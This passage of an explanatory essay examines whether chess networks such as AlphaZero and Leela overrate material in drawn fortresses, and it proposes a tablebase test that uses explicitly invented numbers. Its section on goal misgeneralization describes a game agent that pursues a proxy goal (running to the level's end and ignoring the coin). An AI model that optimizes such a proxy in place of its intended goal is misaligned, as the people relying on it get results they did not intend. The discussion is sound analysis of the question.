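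The idea came from another developer, who proposed training on six-piece positions where the network's evaluation differed from the tablebase result. In Kappe's sample of 18-piece positions from Lichess, the share that Ender misjudged by this measure fell from 12% to just above 6% over about 400,000 games. Kappe's *Ender128-80 Released* describes a later version whose training deliberately over-represented such positions, and which was the strongest Ender network up to then.

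Nay Lin Tun reports in *Beyond Leela Zero ( Leela will get part of Stockfish blood)* that a Leela contributor known as jhorthos began using the method on a full-sized network in November 2020, under the name "value repair". In an early test, the repaired network performed as well as its predecessor. A later network in the series played in the final of the 22nd Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Leela Chess Zero.

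This is close to what AlphaZero did with the puzzles, except that software collects the positions and can keep finding new ones. Because it collects only positions on which Stockfish and the network disagree, a fortress that both rate as a win never enters the extra training. Such shared errors may be more likely now than in 2020, because a strong Leela network re-evaluated hundreds of billions of training positions for Stockfish 19.

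## Whether the networks learned material in place of winning

Retraining gave AlphaZero the right values for most of the fortresses it practised on, but it did not show what the wrong values had depended on. They may have depended on material. One way to test this is to check whether the raw value rises with the material lead among positions with the same true result. A draw is worth 0 whether one side is ahead by a pawn or by a queen, so if a network gives higher values to draws with larger leads, material is biasing its estimates.

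Leela's value network does more than count pieces. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested Leela on a composed position in which White wins with the pawn move c4 and loses with a4. Neither move captures anything, so counting pieces would give both the same value. Leela's raw value for White was 0.81 after c4 and −0.63 after a4.

### Three rival explanations

A network could give high values to drawn fortresses for at least three reasons besides material. It may correctly predict the results of its own games, in which defenders make mistakes. It may have trained on too few positions of that kind. Or the true result may take more computation than the network can do in one pass, meaning a single run through its layers. Each explanation makes its own predictions:

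| Explanation | Prediction for drawn positions | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| The value follows material | The value rises with the lead, even among equally rare positions | Training examples in which a lead does not win |
| The value is right about self-play | The value equals the program's average result from the position | Better play in the training games |
| The network lacks data | Errors grow with rarity and favour neither side | More examples of the same kind |
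| One pass is too short | Errors grow with the number of moves needed to establish the result | A larger network, or search |

The effects of scarce data and reliance on material are harder to separate than the table suggests. If a network with too few examples groups positions mainly by material, it will give a rare draw with a large material lead the high average value of positions with similar material. The network would then misjudge the draw because such draws are rare, and would favor the side with more material because it relies on material. The direction of the errors is therefore more informative than their size.

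A program's value estimates can affect the results it records in self-play, which complicates the self-play explanation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a training setup in which players could resign in 80% of the games, and did so when the value put their expected score at 5% or less. Suppose the network rates a fortress that badly for the defender, who would in fact hold it half the time. The defender resigns in 80% of the games and draws half of the rest. That is a draw in 10% of all games, for an expected score of 5%, compared with 25% if resignation were not allowed. The wrong value can therefore produce results that seem to confirm it, unless the defender holds more than half of the games that continue.

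Other programs record estimates as results more directly. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small AlphaZero-style program that plays some games past the point of resignation to check how often resigning would have been a mistake. But if a game reaches the maximum length, the program runs a final search and records its estimate as the result. A network that matches these records perfectly can still be wrong about how the games would have ended.

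### Material in ordinary positions

AlphaZero's raw value does follow material in ordinary chess. The researchers behind *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tried to predict it from piece counts alone, with the formula

*v̂* = tanh(**w** · **d** + *b*)

Here **d** lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has, **w** gives each type of piece a weight, *b* is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total to between −1 and 1. The weights were fitted on 100,000 positions from human games, using only positions where the piece counts differed. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the usual piece values.

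This result doesn't show that the network learned material in place of winning, because an accurate network would give much the same result. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) fits nearly the same formula to the results of AlphaZero's games instead of the network's values. With a pawn set to 1, the fitted values are 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. Material predicts who wins, so a network that predicted every game as well as possible would also appear to use these weights. Only positions with the same true result can show whether a network learned material or winning.

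The order in which AlphaZero learned is more suggestive. Material began to help predict its evaluations at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between versions from different stages of training and described a similar order. The version from 16,000 steps lost material in bad exchanges. The one from 32,000 steps handled material well but underestimated the long-term sacrifices of the version from 64,000 steps. This fits a network that first learns to value material and then learns the exceptions. Fortresses may be an exception that came up too rarely to learn, though nobody tracked how AlphaZero's evaluation of them changed during training.

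The researchers also trained linear models to predict material from each layer of the network. In the fully trained network, Stockfish's material score was easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder to predict from later ones, which suggests that the network uses it as an intermediate step. A plain difference in piece counts, however, became easier to predict in deeper layers. Neither finding shows how much the final value depends on material when the material balance does not match the result.

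Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, took a different approach and measured what each piece contributes to a position. They had Stockfish 17 evaluate a position, removed one piece and had it evaluate the position again. The difference is the value of that piece in that position:

value of *x* = *E*(*P*) − *E*(*P* without *x*)

They collected about 12 million such values from grandmaster games and trained small networks to predict them. A network that received only the piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 0.78 of a pawn on average. Adding the rest of the board reduced the error to 0.65. In one pair of positions, Black has a bishop on g7. The network with the whole board valued the bishop at about 4.5 pawns where White's pawns blocked it and 9.5 where it was helping an attack. The network without the rest of the board valued it at 5.4 in both positions.

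Stockfish's estimates in the study do not simply add up fixed piece values. But each estimate came from a search 20 single moves deep, and the search may account for much of the difference in value between an active bishop and a blocked one. The study is therefore little evidence of how Stockfish values a position without search.

Its method would suit fortresses, where the correct value of a piece is often zero. In the 2017 Penrose position, for example, the game is still a draw if Black loses one of the free bishops. If removing that bishop lowers Black's raw value, the network has given weight to a piece that doesn't affect the result.

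*PAWN* also gives a reason for caution in measuring the effect of material. It valued rooks at only 3.77 pawns and queens at 5.14. Tang and colleagues suggest these values are low because Stockfish now ties its scores to winning chances, which barely change once a side is well ahead. A value network also has little room to raise an already high estimate, so a small increase when a side is far ahead would not show that material has stopped mattering.

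### Errors when the material stays the same

Some of Leela's errors have nothing to do with material. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change the result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this symmetry to find errors without knowing the true result. They generated 200,000 pawnless positions in which both sides had the same pieces, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference between Leela's estimates. Leela searched 400 positions for each estimate. They gave Stockfish 15.1 the same test, with enough search to match Leela's playing strength.

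| Difference on a scale from −1 to 1 | Leela | Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 0.1 | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because Stockfish's scores convert to a certain win or loss more readily than Leela's do. Leela's scores differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 positions, which is the gap between a certain draw and an even chance of a draw or a win. Material was level in every position and stayed level, so counting pieces cannot explain these differences.

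The most likely cause is uneven training data. Positions with so many pieces and no pawns rarely arise in games, and when they do, the kings are more often on some sides of the board than others. This would support the explanation that networks err in any direction on rare positions. But the differences are mostly small, and noise of this size would not produce the confident wrong values that engines gave to many of the drawn Penrose positions. The test also cannot show whether errors grow with a material lead, because the two sides always had equal material.

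These were also searched values, and raw values are much less consistent. In another test, on 400,000 positions from master games, Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's estimates before and after it played its own recommended move, which should hardly change the estimate. The estimate changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of cases with a search of 400 positions, and in 11.2% of cases without search. Some of the recommended moves are captures, so the test does not hold material fixed, but the result shows that a few raw values are weak evidence for any explanation. This limitation also applies to the two published raw-value charts for Penrose positions.

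A study of move prediction gives indirect evidence about how networks handle rare positions. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves. They removed from the training data every position that could arise only through promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network chose Stockfish's first move in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of puzzles with excluded kinds of position. It did so on only 2% of artificial boards where White had up to 15 knights and 4 rooks.

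The near-tie on puzzles suggests that an unfamiliar set of pieces does not by itself ruin a network's play. The sharp drop on the artificial boards is partly due to the scoring, since White has many good moves there and the network gets credit only for choosing Stockfish's top move. The study did not test the network's value estimates, so it cannot show whether the network would have overrated the side with more pieces.

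### What one pass through a network can compute

A network does the same amount of computation for every position. The version of Leela studied in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it runs through those layers once whether the position has a mate in one or requires a 50-move defence.

One pass can still take some future moves into account. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) locates the mechanisms for this in the part of Leela's network that the policy and the value share. Researchers could also read from AlphaZero's layers whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. But looking a few moves ahead cannot show that a barrier will hold for 50 moves, so the network has to recognise the barrier from the arrangement of the pieces.

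This kind of recognition is very hard in some games. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column shows who wins. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play; otherwise, the player to move can win. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Removing one counter from the heap of 3, for example, leaves a single one in the right-hand column, so the opponent can win.

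The winner in Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It could handle fewer than 10 heaps, but on larger boards its value estimates were no better than guesses, and adjusting the training settings hardly helped. They explain that if even a small part of a Nim position is hidden, it is impossible to tell from the rest who is winning. In chess, the visible part of a position usually gives a good deal of information about who is winning.

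Fortresses seem to expose a different limit than large games of Nim do. In a large game of Nim, the network has no useful clue to who is winning, so its errors should go in both directions. The extra material in a fortress is a clue, but it is misleading there even though it is right in most positions.

Parity does matter in some chess endings, where the result depends on which side runs out of safe moves first. Zhou and Riis composed the position with c4 and a4 to work this way, like Nim with heaps of three and two. Leela's policy favored the losing move, giving a4 a probability of 50.4% and the winning move c4 only 20.7%. In this small case, the raw value ranked the moves correctly in one pass, and three simulations were enough for the search to do the same.

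The network's computation is also enough to judge at least some fortresses, since AlphaZero's raw values were correct on both published Penrose positions after it had practised them. Limited computation may explain errors in judging defences that depend on a single bishop move, but it is a poor explanation for errors on the 2017 position, whose barrier is simple and does not involve parity.

Another distinction from Zhou and Riis, between champions and experts, fits the fortress results better. A champion gets the best result from the starting position, perhaps by steering the game towards familiar positions, while an expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. Self-play trains a program to be a champion, and a program can become one without learning to judge a kind of fortress that its own games avoid.

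### A failure of skill or a different goal

If a network does overrate material, AI safety researchers would ask whether it lacks a skill or has learned the wrong goal. They call the second possibility goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a case in which an agent does badly in new conditions because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

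That agent also had a value network, whose estimates had come to depend on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Testing chess networks requires the same kind of comparison, varying the proxy and the intended goal one at a time.

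Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions but pursue some other goal instead. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little extra training would teach it the task much faster than learning from scratch. Otherwise, they count the error as a failure of capability.

An engine that shuffles its pieces in a drawn fortress for 50 moves meets neither definition, however high its estimate, because a draw was the best result it could get. A wrong value matters only when it changes the result. For example, a defender might avoid a fortress that would have saved the game, or an attacker might give up a win for a position it rates even higher.

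In the game between Petrosian and Hazai, White gave up a win by taking the queen Black offered. Guid and Bratko show that the board locks after 1.Nxb6 cxb6 2.h4 gxh4 3.Qd2 h3 4.gxh3 h4. The winning plan starts with Qd2 instead. The knight steps back to b2, the king goes through b3 to a4, and the knight then goes through d3 and c1 to b3, where it attacks the pawn on a5. Winning that pawn takes eight moves, but it is enough to win the game.

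The leading engines of 2012 all took the queen. They played capably and gave up a win for material, as Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires. But their handwritten evaluations awarded points for pieces, so the error came from the goal programmers had given them. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases because their definition requires a correct training signal. AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games, could in principle qualify. Stockfish's current network is a doubtful case because it learned largely from search scores that may have been too high in fortresses.

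There is a good argument that even a trained network's errors are failures of skill. AlphaZero's program doesn't reward material. Its search scores checkmates and draws exactly, and an engine that finds a forced checkmate will play it instead of capturing a queen. On this view, an engine that overrates a fortress still chooses moves to win, but it predicts the result badly.

The opposing argument is that most searches never reach the end of the game, so the engine has only the network's value to distinguish one quiet position from another. If that value is biased towards material, a search that maximises it will favour collecting pieces over wins that take longer to demonstrate. The engine plays this way even if the bias is described as a bad forecast.

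Longer searches could help settle this. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent that plans ahead should make fewer incompetent mistakes as its model of the world improves. But if its estimate of which outcomes are worth reaching is biased, better planning can lead it more reliably to a bad one. A chess engine already has a perfect model of the rules, so the nearest equivalent to improving its model is searching longer. If mistakes like 1.Nxb6 become steadily rarer as search grows, they look like failures of skill. If they first become more common, because the engine gets better at finding ways to win material before it can see that the result is a draw, the bias in its value estimate is causing them.

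Shah and colleagues' condition remains untested, because AlphaZero practised the Penrose puzzles throughout a whole training run, which is much more than a little extra training. Practice on other fortresses did not carry over to the 2017 barrier. If that failure is typical, the network lacks the capability to handle unfamiliar barriers, and its errors on them would not count as goal misgeneralization by this definition.

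### A deciding test

To isolate the effect of material, a test on quiet tablebase draws would compare only positions with the same number of pieces, the same half-move clock and about the same frequency in Leela's training games. Leela's networks normally receive earlier positions as well as the current one, but a tablebase position has no history. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses a network adapted to take only the current board, without making it weaker. Averaging the raw value over mirror images of each position would remove some of the inconsistency that Fluri and colleagues found.

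The next step is to fit a line, *v* = *a* + *bm*, where *v* is the raw value for the stronger side and *m* is its lead in points. Since every position is a draw, *b* should be zero. If many values are close to 1, the tanh curve would be better than a line. The program then plays each position out against itself many times, with its training settings but without resignation. The average result shows how much of the raw value comes from real mistakes by the defender.

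The numbers in this table are invented. Each row stands for 1,000 drawn positions with six pieces, all about equally rare.

| Lead in points | Average raw value | Average self-play result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The raw value rises by 0.06 for each extra point of material, but the self-play result rises by only 0.01. Defenders' mistakes would account for a sixth of the trend, and the remaining 0.05 per point would come from the network overrating material. If the two columns had matched in every row, the network would have predicted the results of its own games correctly. If the average difference had stayed near zero while individual positions had large errors in both directions, a lack of data would be the better explanation. If the trend disappeared among positions that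 take equally long to resolve, the limits of a single forward pass would explain it.

Repeating the test on rarer and more common endings would show whether the bias toward material depends on the amount of data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the excess is 0.05 per point in rare endings and 0.01 in endings that are 100 times as common. The network would then be relying more on material where it has few examples. An excess of 0.05 in both would mean that more examples of the same endings do not reduce the bias.

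A clear trend would not prove that the network learned material in place of winning unless the tester also checked won positions with the same pieces. If wins with a five-point lead averaged 0.95 and draws with the same lead averaged 0.34, the network would be distinguishing them fairly well despite its bias. If the draws averaged 0.93, the network would have learned material almost entirely in place of winning.

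Finally, the tester should check whether the bias affects the choice of moves. In one test position, White has a king on f7, a bishop on f1 and a pawn on g5, and Black has a king on h8 and a pawn on h6. White can win a pawn with gxh6, but this leaves White with an h-pawn and the wrong bishop, and Black draws by playing Kh7 and capturing the pawn. The quiet move g6 wins. Black has to reply h5, and after Bd3 h4, g7 is checkmate.

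Tablebases contain many positions in which a capture draws and a quiet move wins, and many in which only the capture wins. The tester would collect 1,000 of each and see which move leads to the higher raw value. If the network rated the wrong move higher in 100 of each, it would be making mistakes without favoring captures. If it wrongly rated the capture higher 300 times and the quiet move 60 times, material would be influencing its ratings. Running the same positions with 100 and then 10,000 simulations would show whether search removes that bias or at first makes it stronger.
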